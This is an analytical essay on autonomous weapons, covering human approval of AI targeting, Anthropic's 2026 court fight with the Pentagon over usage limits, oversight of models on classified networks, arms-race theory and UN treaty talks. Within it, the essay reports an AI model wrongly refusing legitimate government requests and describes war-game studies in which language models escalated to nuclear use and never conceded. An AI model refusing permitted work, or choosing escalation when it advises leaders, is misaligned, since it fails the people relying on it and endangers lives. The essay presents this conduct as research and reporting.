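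An army could test whether officers are checking targets by secretly adding some it knows are wrong and counting how many the officers catch. Airports test baggage screeners this way, by inserting images of weapons into X-rays of harmless bags. The army would have to make it impossible to send the planted targets to a real weapon. Planting them would also help keep officers vigilant, because people who regularly encounter errors have a reason to keep looking for them. Hawley similarly wants crews to train on hard cases instead of routine drills.

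An officer's power to refuse a strike depends on incentives as well as rules. The Pentagon's counter-drone memorandum apparently requires an explanation for each refused equipment request but not for each approved one. If the same rule applied to strikes, refusal rates would probably fall towards zero.

### If approval is weak

Critics of autonomous weapons conclude from cases like these that approval can be a formality, and that people must therefore set limits on targets, place and time before an attack begins. The Tornado case supports them, because the British inquiry thought the computer's criteria should have been much tighter and based on the known threat from Iraq. A planner with a week to set those criteria could have done more to protect the Tornado than the crew could in a minute.

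But the loose criteria and the choice of automatic mode were also early human decisions. Moving a decision earlier gives people more time to make it, but also lets a mistake affect every later attack. Somebody needs to revisit early limits when conditions change, as conditions did in Iraq once almost everything in the sky was friendly.

Defenders of autonomous weapons conclude instead that requiring approval adds little safety if approval is weak. Suppose a program proposes 1,000 targets, of which 100 are wrong. Officers who catch a tenth of the errors prevent 10 wrongful strikes, while officers who catch four-fifths prevent 80. A treaty that required only "human approval" would treat both groups alike. It could do harm if commanders accepted a less accurate program because they believed somebody was checking it, or if investigators blamed an officer who never had a real chance to notice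 the mistake.

That is a good argument against a rule that requires only approval, but it doesn't show that the weapon is safe without the rule. Removing the weak officers would raise the number of wrongful strikes from 90 to 100. An army could instead give its officers more time, show them better evidence or propose fewer targets. The defenders' argument is much stronger when those remedies are impossible. Despite his criticisms, Hawley supports a high level of automation against a mass missile attack.

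Whether human approval is real or empty depends in many ways on design. Engineers decide whether the officer is asked for a judgement before seeing the program's, whether silence counts as consent, whether the crew can stop a missile in flight, and which criteria the crew can change in the field. Hawley complains that Patriot's automatic mode was nearly all or nothing, with few points at which an operator could influence a decision.

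Such choices soon become hard to reverse. Hawley describes American weapons development as an "irreversible waterfall", in which officials fix detailed requirements at the start and leave most serious testing until the design is nearly complete, when there is seldom time or money to change it. *Machine Failing* (2024), by Jeffrey Ding, likewise traces military accidents, including the Vincennes and Patriot cases, to the way armed forces develop and buy software.

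This is a reason to decide early what an operator must know and be able to do, but not to settle every detail before building. Hawley admits that specialists in human error give better advice once a prototype exists, and that designers often have to find out by trial and error whether people and automation work well together. An army could therefore set a requirement before building, such as that an ordinary crew must catch nine out of ten planted errors in the time a real attack would allow. It could then test early prototypes with ordinary crews while the design was still easy to change. If crews could not meet the requirement with any version of the screen, the army would have to confine the weapon to places where such errors are very unlikely, or cancel it.

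Software like Lavender is less likely to go through this process. As with the fuel-planning program, nobody has to order a new weapon, so there may be no prototype stage for testing whether officers notice the software's mistakes.

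## Can AI companies limit military use of their models?

Armed forces increasingly build their software around general-purpose models that private companies train. A company that sells such a model can write limits on its use into the contract. In 2026 Anthropic tried to keep two such limits in its dealings with the Pentagon. The dispute went to two American courts, which reached opposite results.

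### How the dispute began

Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California set out the undisputed facts in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). American defence and intelligence agencies began using Anthropic's model, Claude, in 2024. In July 2025 the Pentagon signed a two-year agreement with Anthropic worth up to $200 million. Pentagon users had looser rules than the public, and by January 2026 they could use Claude for foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations. The rules had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The Pentagon had not treated those two limits as a security risk, and it had cleared Anthropic for top-secret work after 18 months of vetting.

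In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop every restriction and accept a clause allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, exchanged emails and draft wording for three months with Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering. Meanwhile, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered in his strategy memorandum of 9 January that every Pentagon contract for AI services include such a clause.

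On 24 February Hegseth met Amodei, praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns "understandable". He then gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If it refused, he would either label the company a supply-chain risk, which would let the Pentagon shut it out of sensitive systems, or invoke the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the limits. Together, the threats implied that Anthropic was both a danger to national security and essential to it.

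Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next day President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. About an hour later Hegseth announced the label and declared that no company doing business with the military could have any commercial dealings with Anthropic. The formal letter was dated 3 March. On the morning of 4 March, Michael emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to a deal, although two days earlier he had called the company an unacceptable threat to national security in a memorandum.

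### The reasons on each side

Anthropic objected to autonomous weapons mainly because of reliability. Amodei told the Pentagon that Claude was not yet reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, given how grave a mistake could be. He said the company was drawing on its knowledge of how its models fail, not second-guessing military expertise. He accepted that the Pentagon makes military decisions, and repeatedly offered to help it move to another supplier. He objected to surveillance for a different reason. He thought AI could do things with Americans' data that existing law was not written to address, so a promise to follow the law would not protect people enough.

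The Vals AI tests, in which a later Claude model marked a school as a military target, support Amodei's argument about reliability. But a limit based on reliability loses its justification if the models become good enough. The Pentagon can also reply that its own directive requires realistic testing, so an unreliable weapon would never reach the field. However, the Pentagon can rewrite that directive.

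The government's main argument was that voters elect the president, who appoints the people who run the armed forces, but do not elect software suppliers. On this view, the law determines which missions are permissible, commanders choose among them, and a vendor has no say. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026), Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank that supported the Pentagon in court, argues that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but objects to a company supplying critical software while reserving control over its lawful uses.

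The government also had an operational reason. Michael said Anthropic's leaders told him at a meeting on 4 December that the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time for an exception to a limit. A commander under missile attack cannot wait for a supplier's approval. Michael also complained that an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor about the use of Claude in a military operation.

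The argument from authority is strong against a company that wants to approve missions one by one, but weaker against two limits written in advance, which a buyer can read and reject. Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any role in operations beyond its usage policy, and Amodei had told the Pentagon that he had no objection to the operation in question. The government's point about dependence is stronger. In March the Pentagon gave its offices 180 days to remove Claude, which suggests how long a customer may be stuck with a limit that looked harmless when it signed.

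"All lawful uses" is also a looser standard than it sounds. No American statute bans fully autonomous weapons, and the main American rule on them is the Pentagon's own directive. A supplier that agrees to this standard therefore agrees to any use the Pentagon later permits within the law of war.

### Why the two courts disagreed

Hegseth had applied the label under two laws, as Anthropic (2026) noted in its appeal brief, and the company challenged each label in a different court. Lin temporarily blocked the first label, along with Trump's and Hegseth's wider orders, on 26 March, and ruled them unlawful on 27 August. The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, refused in April to suspend the second label and upheld it on 25 September.

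| | California, Judge Lin | Washington, D.C. Circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Law | Section 3252, enacted in 2011 | Section 4713, enacted in 2018 |
| Whose conduct creates the risk | An "adversary" | Any person |
| What they might do | Sabotage, malicious functions or other subversion | The same kinds of sabotage, taking data, or "otherwise manipulate" the product |
| Must the motive be hostile? | Yes | No, according to the majority |
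| Why did Hegseth act? | To punish Anthropic for its public criticism | Because contract talks had failed |
| Result | Label unlawful | Label stands |

According to Lawfare, an online publication on national security law, Congress passed the older law after a foreign intelligence service used malware on a USB stick to get into classified networks. Lin held that the law covers covert hostile acts, not open arguments over contract terms. By then the government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could interfere with Claude during an operation. It also conceded that the technology was no riskier than any other opaque AI model. The government was left with its distrust of Anthropic and its fear that the company might secretly tamper with a future version.

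The government's lawyers had also told her that the label would not stop a contractor from using Claude to write software for national security systems, according to *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk "Designation"*. That is hard to reconcile with a real fear of sabotage.

In Washington, Judge Gregory Katsas wrote the majority opinion and Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Judge Neomi Rao joined Katsas, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon's supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). Anthropic's later petition, quoted in The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*, states that the majority took "manipulate" to mean "arrange, operate, or control", which made the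 company's motive irrelevant.

On that reading, the government had to show much less. *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, explains that the government only had to show that Anthropic trained the model and could in theory supply updates. The majority also cited Claude's past refusals of government requests, although Anthropic had since fixed the problem. According to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026), Katsas wrote of the "deeply sobering prospect" that overly constrained models might shut down and cause military operations to fail.

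The different wording explains how one label could fall while the other survived, but not why the courts disagreed about the Constitution. Lin thought the announcements were retaliation for protected speech because they came a day after Amodei's public statement and attacked the company's "arrogance". The Washington majority agreed that Anthropic's speech was protected but found "no causal connection" between it and the label. Lin also saw no emergency that excused the government from hearing the company first, while the majority pointed to the war with Iran, which began the day after Hegseth's announcement.

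The courts disagreed partly because they were judging different measures. Lin was reviewing Trump's government-wide ban and Hegseth's order to contractors, which his own lawyers conceded had no basis in statute. Those measures are much harder to explain as caution than a label that affects only military purchasing. But the courts also drew opposite conclusions about Hegseth's motive from largely the same events.

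The majority's reading of the newer law has support in the text, which omits the word "adversary", but the reading has no obvious limit. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer asks whether a logistics firm would become a supply-chain risk by refusing to send staff into a war zone without protection, or a cloud provider by threatening to cut off a customer who doesn't pay.

The judges' worry about unpredictable models also supports Anthropic, because Amodei did not want such models choosing targets. At the May hearing, Katsas said the model "might not work in ways the government wants", and Rao called it a "black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. Henderson said she saw no evidence of maliciousness on Anthropic's part and called the label "a spectacular overreach", as Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting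 in court arguments* (2026) reports.

The cases were about what the government may do, other than stop buying, to a company that refuses to sell its model without limits. Neither court said that the Pentagon must buy a model with limits it dislikes, or that a company must sell one without them. In her March ruling, Lin observed that the Pentagon "could just stop using Claude", according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Wins Court Order Pausing Trump Ban on AI Tool*. While the Washington ruling stands, contractors may have to find and report any use of Claude in their Pentagon work, and stop it if told to.

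Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit on 13 October to rehear the case. On 18 November the government urged the full court to refuse, saying the case raises no legal questions of broad significance (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). By 20 November the court had not announced a decision. Most rehearing petitions fail, but Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thought a rehearing likely because the court has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

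### OpenAI's limits and Anthropic's

OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the break with Anthropic. It agreed to let the Pentagon use its models for all lawful purposes but also announced limits. Its July 2026 principles rule out using its models to direct autonomous weapons or to make high-stakes automated decisions.

OpenAI's limit on weapons sounds almost the same as Anthropic's, but the two differ in who decides when the limit applies. The contract wording that OpenAI published in February barred its system from independently directing autonomous weapons only where law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control. American policy requires "appropriate levels of human judgment", which a commander can exercise before launch. If the contract wording still governs, it would probably not keep OpenAI's models out of a tank-hunting drone that senior reviewers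 had approved. Anthropic's limit did not depend on Pentagon policy, which is why the Pentagon objected to it.

OpenAI's ban on high-stakes automated decisions could be broader than Anthropic's two limits, because it might cover a program that lists people to kill. But if an officer approves each name after 20 seconds, as sources said happened with Lavender, a human has formally made the decision. Anthropic's limit on autonomous warfare has the same gap, since Claude could propose targets without breaking it as long as a person approved each one.

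Anthropic issued its own rules on 8 October, 13 days after it lost in Washington, but the dispute continued. Freedom Bunker's *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that Michael told CNBC on 20 November that Anthropic's terms forbid "battlefield management applications" and weapons development. He said that weapons developers make up the Pentagon's supply chain, so a product they cannot use is a risk to that supply chain. The limits he listed are much broader than the two in the court record. He may have been describing the terms for ordinary customers, which were always stricter than those for the Pentagon.

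### Who checks a classified network?

The facts that helped Anthropic in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California also show how little it could do to enforce its limits. Anthropic cannot see what the Pentagon asks Claude, and it cannot alter a deployed model or shut it down. The military version contains a monitor that scores each request for risk, but Anthropic cannot read the scores and the monitor cannot block anything. The court record describes the usage policy as a purely contractual limit. If an officer used Claude to run an autonomous weapon, the company would find out only if somebody told it.

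Asking questions can also hurt a company. Michael's memorandum listed the executive's question about a military operation among the reasons for treating Anthropic as hostile. Other suppliers will have noticed, and an employee who suspects a breach now has a reason to keep quiet.

Software companies often deal with a similar problem through audits, in which the seller or an accountant inspects the customer's records. On a classified network, the auditor would need a security clearance and independence from the commanders using the model. The Pentagon's inspector general or the Government Accountability Office could start with the risk scores the monitor already records and report breaches to Congress. Such audits would avoid the government's main objection because they would give Anthropic no control over operations. They would still miss some breaches, because a request to count the lorries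 in a photograph looks innocent whatever the count is for.

OpenAI chose a different arrangement, saying when it announced its agreement that it would provide its models only through the cloud, keep control of its own safety software and have cleared employees involved. A model in a distant data centre cannot guide a drone that has lost its radio link, so the cloud rule excludes some autonomous weapons without anyone having to check. It does not prevent the military from using the models to draw up target lists. Cleared employees might notice a misuse, but secrecy law could prevent them from telling the public. Amodei called OpenAI's safeguards "safety theater" in an internal memo, though he was not a neutral judge because his company had just lost the work to OpenAI.

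OpenAI's arrangement also casts some doubt on the government's case. The Pentagon accepted it even though it gives OpenAI more continuing control over its model than Anthropic ever had. The Pentagon probably treated the two companies differently because OpenAI had agreed to the clause on lawful uses, not because Anthropic was better placed to interfere.

A company could instead train a model to refuse forbidden tasks. The training would apply wherever the model was deployed, including on classified networks. This is the closest a seller of general-purpose models can come to deciding their use before selling them. But the model has to recognise forbidden tasks, and it may refuse legitimate work. In 2025 the ordinary commercial version of Claude refused some requests from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention until Anthropic and its partners fixed the problem.

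Trained refusals also create a legal danger for the company. The Washington majority treated past refusals, and the power to shape a model through training, as evidence of risk. Under its ruling, a limit that the model enforces gives the government a stronger argument for blacklisting the supplier than a clause that nobody can enforce. The company could address the fear of secret tampering by telling the customer about every trained refusal before the sale and letting it test them, but this would not help a commander who discovered mid-battle that the model was wrongly refusing a task.

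### When another company takes the work

Google had faced a similar choice over Project Maven, which the Pentagon started in 2017 to find people and vehicles in drone video automatically. Thousands of Google employees signed a letter opposing the company's involvement. In June 2018 Google said it would not renew the contract, and days later it published principles that ruled out designing AI for weapons.

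Google's decision was easier to keep than Anthropic's because it limited Google's own work. Google's managers did not need to inspect a classified network to know whether their engineers were writing software for Maven. Anthropic was trying to limit what a customer did with a finished product. A company that wants a limit it can enforce should therefore decide which jobs its own staff will not do, such as fine-tuning a model on military targets or connecting it to a weapon. This counts as deciding before building, because a general-purpose model needs that work before it can guide a weapon. Such a limit does less to prevent the use of AI for target lists, which an officer can request from an ordinary chatbot.

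After Google withdrew from Maven, other contractors continued the work, and Palantir's Maven Smart System became the targeting software that the Pentagon used in the war with Iran. By then Claude was embedded in the Pentagon's targeting platform, so Anthropic, a company known for its limits on autonomous weapons, was supplying the kind of project that Google's employees had rejected. In February 2025 Google removed the pledge about weapons from its principles, less than seven years after making it. A company's managers can drop a voluntary pledge at any time, without a vote or a public hearing.

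Hegseth made the same point about competition at the February meeting, when he told Amodei that the Pentagon had many other vendors who had never raised such concerns. How much a refusal achieves depends on how good those vendors' models are. If the refusing company's model is six months ahead of its rivals, the military is set back about six months, plus the time needed to rebuild its software around another model. If several companies offer equally good models, it loses only the time needed to rebuild.

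That delay could still be useful if legislators act during it. The Senate committee's bill would apply its conditions on supervision and records to autonomous weapons whichever company supplied the model, so a supplier could not lose the contract to a rival by asking for those conditions.

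## Can limits hold while rivals build? Competition and the treaty talks

A government that gives up a weapon has the same problem as an AI company that turns down military work, because somebody else may build the weapon anyway. A national law can bind every supplier in one country, but binding a rival's army would take an agreement between states, which diplomats have been discussing in Geneva since 2014.

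### What a state risks either way

If one army let its drones look for targets by themselves while its enemy had a pilot choose each target, jamming and a shortage of pilots would hold back only the second army. Its government would be asking soldiers to die for a rule that the other side ignored.

How much a state loses depends on what it gives up. The two-tier treaty that campaigners want would still allow most missile defence. It would also allow most of the guidance software that has helped Ukrainian drones hit more often, because a pilot still picks the target. A state that gave up only autonomous weapons that target people would therefore keep the advantages best supported by evidence. It would lose the chance to fight with very few pilots, which matters most to a small country with a large and hostile neighbour.

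Supporters of limits think that joining the race is dangerous too. When a UN committee approved the first resolution on these weapons in 2023, its members' worries included an arms race, a lower threshold for conflict and the spread of the weapons to armed groups, according to the UN's *First Committee Approves New Resolution on Lethal Autonomous Weapons*. Critics object that force gets used more often when it is easier to use, and the worry about the threshold applies that objection to the decision to go to war.

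*Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?* (News, 2026) reports that the UN human rights office warned before the November 2026 conference that armed groups and criminals would find it easier to obtain weapons aimed at people unless states prohibited such weapons. A ban would help most with purpose-built weapons, because armies couldn't lose or sell weapons they had never stocked. It would do less about improvised ones. The drone that struck the petrol station in Zaporizhzhia ran on a commercial chip, and an armed group can copy software as easily as an army can.

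Machines can also speed up a crisis. Suppose 500 armed machines face one another across a border, and each mistakes something harmless for an attack once in 100,000 days. One of them will fire by mistake about every 200 days. If soldiers on the other side decide whether to reply, most of these incidents will probably end with a complaint. If machines return fire within seconds, both sides may lose dozens of them before any officer knows what has happened.

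Losing a machine can also calm a crisis. In June 2019 Iran shot down an American surveillance drone. President Trump called off a retaliatory strike, saying that killing an estimated 150 people would be out of proportion to the loss of an unmanned aircraft. Calling it off would have been much harder for him if a crew had died. Letting machines respond with force before a person has decided to is much more dangerous than having nobody on board.

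### The race as a choice between two states

Game theorists often describe an arms race as a Prisoner's Dilemma. Two countries each choose whether to build a weapon or hold back. The scores in the table are invented. In each cell, the first number is how good the result is for Country A, and the second is how good it is for Country B.

| | B holds back | B builds |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
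| A builds | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B holds back, A does better by building (4 instead of 3). If B builds, A still does better by building (1 instead of 0). B reasons the same way, so both build and get 1 each, although each would have gotten 3 if both had held back.

Restraint is possible because countries choose again every year. Suppose country B holds back until it catches country A building, then builds for good. A gains one point a year by cheating until B finds out, then loses two points a year. If A's government values each year at 80% of the year before, A comes out ahead when it can hide the cheating for five years, but not when B discovers it within four. Verification can therefore deter A in this example even if it takes up to four years.

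Fear of the weapons themselves also changes the choice. If both governments come to believe that automated forces could start a war nobody wanted, building alone might be worth only 2. Each country then does best by copying the other, and A should hold back if it thinks there is at least an even chance that B will. Fear of the other side has the opposite effect, because it makes A think B is less likely to hold back.

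Habit also helps limits hold, though more slowly. An army that has gone 20 years without a particular weapon has no units trained to use it, no budget for it and few officers who want it. But habit can't protect a limit on something armies already use every day.

The model leaves out a government that expects to win the race. If A would get 4 when both build because its industry is so much better, it has no reason to accept a deal. Some of the opposition in Geneva probably comes from governments that think this way, and neither inspectors nor trust would change their minds.

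### Why software is harder to inspect than hardware

Inspectors who check a limit on long-range missiles can count silos and measure launchers, and can do much of the counting by satellite. But an autonomous drone may have the same airframe, camera, chip and warhead as a piloted one. An engineer can load different software onto it in minutes, then restore the old version before inspectors arrive.

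Few armies would let inspectors read a drone's software, because details of its classifier would help an enemy fool it. Inspectors would also have to confirm that the drone runs the version they read. They could instead cut the drone's radio link and see whether it still attacks. But a drone that guides itself over the last stretch would also continue towards a target its pilot had marked, so the test would have to show whether the pilot or the software chose the target.

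Some evidence is easier to get. An army with 100,000 attack drones but only 500 trained pilots presumably plans for many of the drones to fly without pilots. Tamper-proof records could let a state show afterwards that a person had picked a target, and experts can learn a lot from wreckage, as they did in Zaporizhzhia. But most of this evidence appears only after a war has started. In the model's terms, a state might hide its cheating for much longer than five years.

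### Language models in simulated crises

In the model, people make the choices, but researchers have also tested language models in that role. In 2024 Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues had language models run eight imaginary countries. The models tended to escalate, often by building up arms, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons. The same year Max Lamparth and colleagues compared language models with American national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China. The models were significantly more aggressive, and their choices depended heavily on how the researchers described the crisis. Both studies used models that companies have long since replaced.

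In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne, who studies strategy at King's College London, describes a longer test with three newer models: Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash. In each game, two models led rival nuclear powers through a crisis, such as a contest over resources or a fear that the other side would strike first. Each pair played six games, and each model played one against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

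On each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which didn't have to match the announcement. The options ran from surrender to all-out nuclear war. Both sides chose at the same time, which Payne compares to a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. To imitate accidents, the simulation occasionally replaced a side's choice with a more violent one and told only that side.

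Claude used battlefield nuclear weapons in 86% of its games, Gemini in 79% and GPT-5.2 in 64%. All-out nuclear war happened three times, once because Gemini chose it and twice because an accident pushed GPT-5.2's already extreme choice up to that level. Opponents reduced their level of force after only a quarter of 268 nuclear threats and strikes. The models never chose any of the eight options that involved conceding something, even when they were losing.

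GPT-5.2 used nuclear weapons in 17% of its open-ended games and in every game with a deadline, so an evaluator who had tested it only without deadlines would have thought it cautious. Payne points out that the deadlines were part of particular scenarios, so other features of those scenarios may explain some of the difference.

These results are weak evidence about what a real government would do. No lives were at stake in the games, and the instructions described one of the two leaders as willing to take risks. No people played the same games, so the figures can't show that models are more warlike than humans playing for points. The samples are also tiny. GPT-5.2's 17% in open-ended games is one game out of six. The study is relevant to software that advises leaders in a crisis, but has little bearing on a drone that matches shapes and has no strategy.

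In a separate vote in 2025, the General Assembly demanded human control over nuclear command and communications systems, including those that use AI. The resolution passed by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee*. The United States, Russia, Britain and France voted against it. The three Western powers had already declared that people would keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons, but they evidently preferred to make that promise in their own words.

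### What the bans on lasers and landmines suggest

The ban on blinding lasers is the campaigners' favourite precedent because states agreed on it in 1995, before armies had used the weapon widely. It is a protocol to the CCW, so states adopted it by consensus. The United States, Russia and China have all joined it, and it does not provide for inspections.

The protocol also required armies to give up very little. It covers only lasers designed to blind people permanently, so armies kept the lasers that measure distances and guide bombs, although those can damage eyes too. An army that could blind a soldier with a laser could usually shoot him with a rifle instead, which is why few generals thought they needed the weapon.

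Generals wanted landmines, but many governments still agreed to ban them. When the CCW agreed only to tighter restrictions in 1996, Canada invited willing governments to complete a full ban on anti-personnel mines outside the convention within about a year. In December 1997, 122 states signed the treaty in Ottawa, though the United States, Russia, China and India did not.

The treaty still affected states that stayed out. Legal trade in these mines almost stopped, and few governments now defend them in principle. A UN committee passed a resolution supporting the treaty by 162 votes to none, with 20 abstentions, according to a document from the Convention on Cluster Munitions. But Russia has laid mines across much of Ukraine since 2022. Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states have since left the treaty, and a Reuters report carried by Al-Monitor (2026) links their withdrawals to Russian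 threats.

The two-state model would predict those departures. Holding back alone carries little risk for Portugal or Costa Rica, which have no rival on the border, but a great deal for Finland, which borders Russia. A treaty on autonomous weapons without Russia would probably hold and fail in the same countries.

Autonomous weapons fall between the mine and laser precedents. Like mines, they are cheap and useful, and software has no single recognisable form that a treaty could name. But a ban limited to weapons that choose and attack people would be closer to the laser ban, because most armies do not yet depend on them. Activists say drones that can strike independently have appeared in some conflicts but are not yet widespread, according to Texas Public Radio's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). The laser precedent will become less useful as the talks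 continue and more armies come to depend on these weapons.

### How one state can hold up the talks

The consensus rule gives every party to the CCW a veto. At the 2021 review conference, opposition from Russia, the United States and others prevented an agreement to regulate autonomous weapons, and the subject went back to the experts, according to Stern's *Internationale Gemeinschaft scheitert mit Ächtung sogenannter Killer-Roboter*. A state can also cause delay by disputing procedure. By late 2023 the parties could not agree on their own rules of procedure, according to Stop Killer Robots' *2023 CCW falls short of the UN Secretary-General and ICRC calls*. The monitoring group Reaching Critical Will reported that the parties' 2025 annual meeting lasted 31 minutes and had no general debate.

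Excélsior's *Los países enfrentan el desafío de regular los "robots asesinos"* reports that before the November 2026 conference, Russia fought over procedure to stop the European Union from denouncing the war in Ukraine at the meeting. Procedural disagreements then kept the conference from reviewing how well states were following existing rules.

The consensus rule keeps the states most able to build these weapons in the negotiations, which is a serious argument for it. At a preparatory meeting in September 2026, Singapore's delegate said that a binding treaty would hardly be effective if those states stayed out, according to the automatic transcript in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. But the rule also lets those states limit what the others can agree on.

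### What the experts kept and what they removed

The experts' report of 4 September came out of 30 days of formal meetings over three years. It contains a description of the weapons, a requirement for control and human judgment, measures to reduce risk at each stage of a weapon's life, and provisions on responsibility. The American delegate especially praised the passages on human judgment.

In August the ICRC said states must not remove certain parts of the draft. One prohibited autonomous weapons whose effects users could not anticipate and limit as the law requires. Another required autonomous weapons to be predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable. In September, Brazil's delegate said the final text no longer mentioned reliability, predictability or traceability and did not properly recognise the prohibition. Austria's delegate said a few delegations had brought fundamental changes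 at the last minute. The chair, a Dutch ambassador, had acknowledged when he presented the report that every delegation felt it had made difficult concessions and that the work was not complete.

The draft already lacked the two rules the ICRC most wanted to add: a ban on weapons that target people, and a rule restricting other weapons to targets that are military by nature. According to Italy's delegate, the final text also allows people to exercise judgment and control "directly or indirectly". A commander who studied a valley and then released the tank-hunting drone could probably meet that requirement.

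### What states want

On 29 October a UN committee voted 163 to 5, with 9 abstentions, for a resolution calling for negotiations. The United States, Russia, Israel, North Korea and Belarus voted against, and China abstained, according to The Times of Israel's *UN to debate rules for ‘killer robots’*. Support has barely changed since the committee's first resolution, which won 164 votes in 2023, but the request has become much stronger. In 2023 states asked the Secretary-General for a report. In December 2025 the UN General Assembly's *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* called on the CCW's members to finish the experts' text "with a view to future negotiations", and 164 states again voted in favour. The United States was not among the five opponents in 2023, so its position had hardened by the October vote.

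Resolutions of this kind don't bind anyone, and 163 states are not ready to sign a treaty. Stop Killer Robots counts 130 that support binding rules of some kind. About 100 backed binding rules on a short timetable at the November conference, according to The Jerusalem Post's *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028*, which carried a Reuters report. The main positions before the conference were these:

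| Who | What they wanted |
|---|---|
| Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama | Negotiations on rules to prevent or limit killing by machines without human control |
| The ICRC and campaigners | A binding protocol negotiated within a year |
| United States | A five-year process leading to a non-binding text, with voluntary exchanges about national practice |
| Russia | More expert talks, no new prohibitions, and each state free to choose its own form of human control |
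| China | A next step that everyone accepts, with binding rules only once conditions are ripe |

Russia also told the September meeting that autonomous weapons could reduce the harm done in war, an argument close to Arkin's. Its delegate called discussion in any other forum counterproductive, which is understandable because Russia has a veto in this one.

China's position is the hardest to interpret. Its delegate said in September that China supports "continuous development of rules" within the convention, without saying what the rules should be. Laure de Roucy-Rochegonde of the French Institute of International Relations describes the position as carefully ambiguous. China gives up nothing by supporting a binding treaty at some later date while the United States and Russia are blocking one.

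### Two more years

The conference ended with a compromise after 4 a.m. on 21 November. The experts have two years to "elaborate" an instrument and may recommend whether it should be binding. Some delegations had rejected the word "negotiate", according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*.

News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports that Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the result a significant achievement and said that a binding treaty was still possible. The ICRC regretted a missed opportunity. Nakamitsu is right that states have moved forward, because the experts previously had to list elements for an instrument and now have to develop the instrument itself. The parties will still decide by consensus in 2028, so Russia or the United States can refuse a binding text as easily as it could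 this year. But unlike this year, a government that refuses will have a complete draft in front of it and will have to explain which rules it rejects.

Two years is also a long time for this technology. The US Army plans to field new autonomous artillery and missile systems by fiscal year 2028, so the weapons and the draft rules may be ready at about the same time.

### Ways round the veto

Article 8 of the convention allows negotiations to open without consensus. Any party can propose a new protocol, and the UN Secretary-General must convene a conference if a majority agrees. Stop Killer Robots' *Taking the next step, protecting humanity* (2026) puts that majority at 65 of the 128 parties, and 66 had already said they were ready to negotiate on the basis of the experts' draft. The margin is thin, and some of those states might not want to provoke Russia and the United States. Opponents could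 also argue that any state can still veto the resulting protocol, because Article 8 requires a conference to adopt protocols in the same way as states adopted the convention, which was by consensus.

Willing states could negotiate a treaty outside the convention instead, as they did with landmines. UNA-UK, a British group that supports the United Nations, called for this approach after the 2021 conference failed. The General Assembly is another possible venue, since no state has a veto there. States used it in 2017 to negotiate a treaty banning nuclear weapons, but no nuclear-armed state has joined.

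South Africa, which wants negotiations, warned in September against moving them elsewhere because it feared that rival forums would deepen the divisions. A treaty without the main military powers would not change what happens on the front line in Ukraine. It could still stop its members from making, buying or exporting the weapons, which would slow their spread to smaller armies and armed groups. It might also give companies and engineers in member countries a legal reason to refuse to work on them. These benefits would come mostly from places where nobody was about to use the weapons.

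### Promises without a treaty

Governments have also made political promises, which can include countries that would never sign a treaty. In February 2023 the Netherlands held the first international summit on responsible military AI in The Hague, where the United States launched a declaration on military AI and autonomy. Nearly 60 governments have endorsed it, promising legal reviews, realistic testing, training against automation bias and a way to switch off systems that behave in unintended ways. China and Russia have not endorsed it.

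About 60 countries supported the document from the second summit, in Seoul in 2024, but China did not. At the third, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 countries present signed the final text, and the United States joined China in not signing. The American government has become warier of even modest measures. In 2025 it was one of five states that voted against a UN resolution, supported by 167, that mainly arranged informal discussions of military AI in Geneva.

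States can easily sign a declaration and then ignore it, since no inspector checks whether they test their weapons realistically. The voluntary exchanges that the United States offered in September could be more useful than a declaration if states use them to show one another their test results and weapon reviews. If an army explained how it tests a drone's software, its rivals would have something to check. No state has yet offered that under any proposed limit on autonomous weapons.
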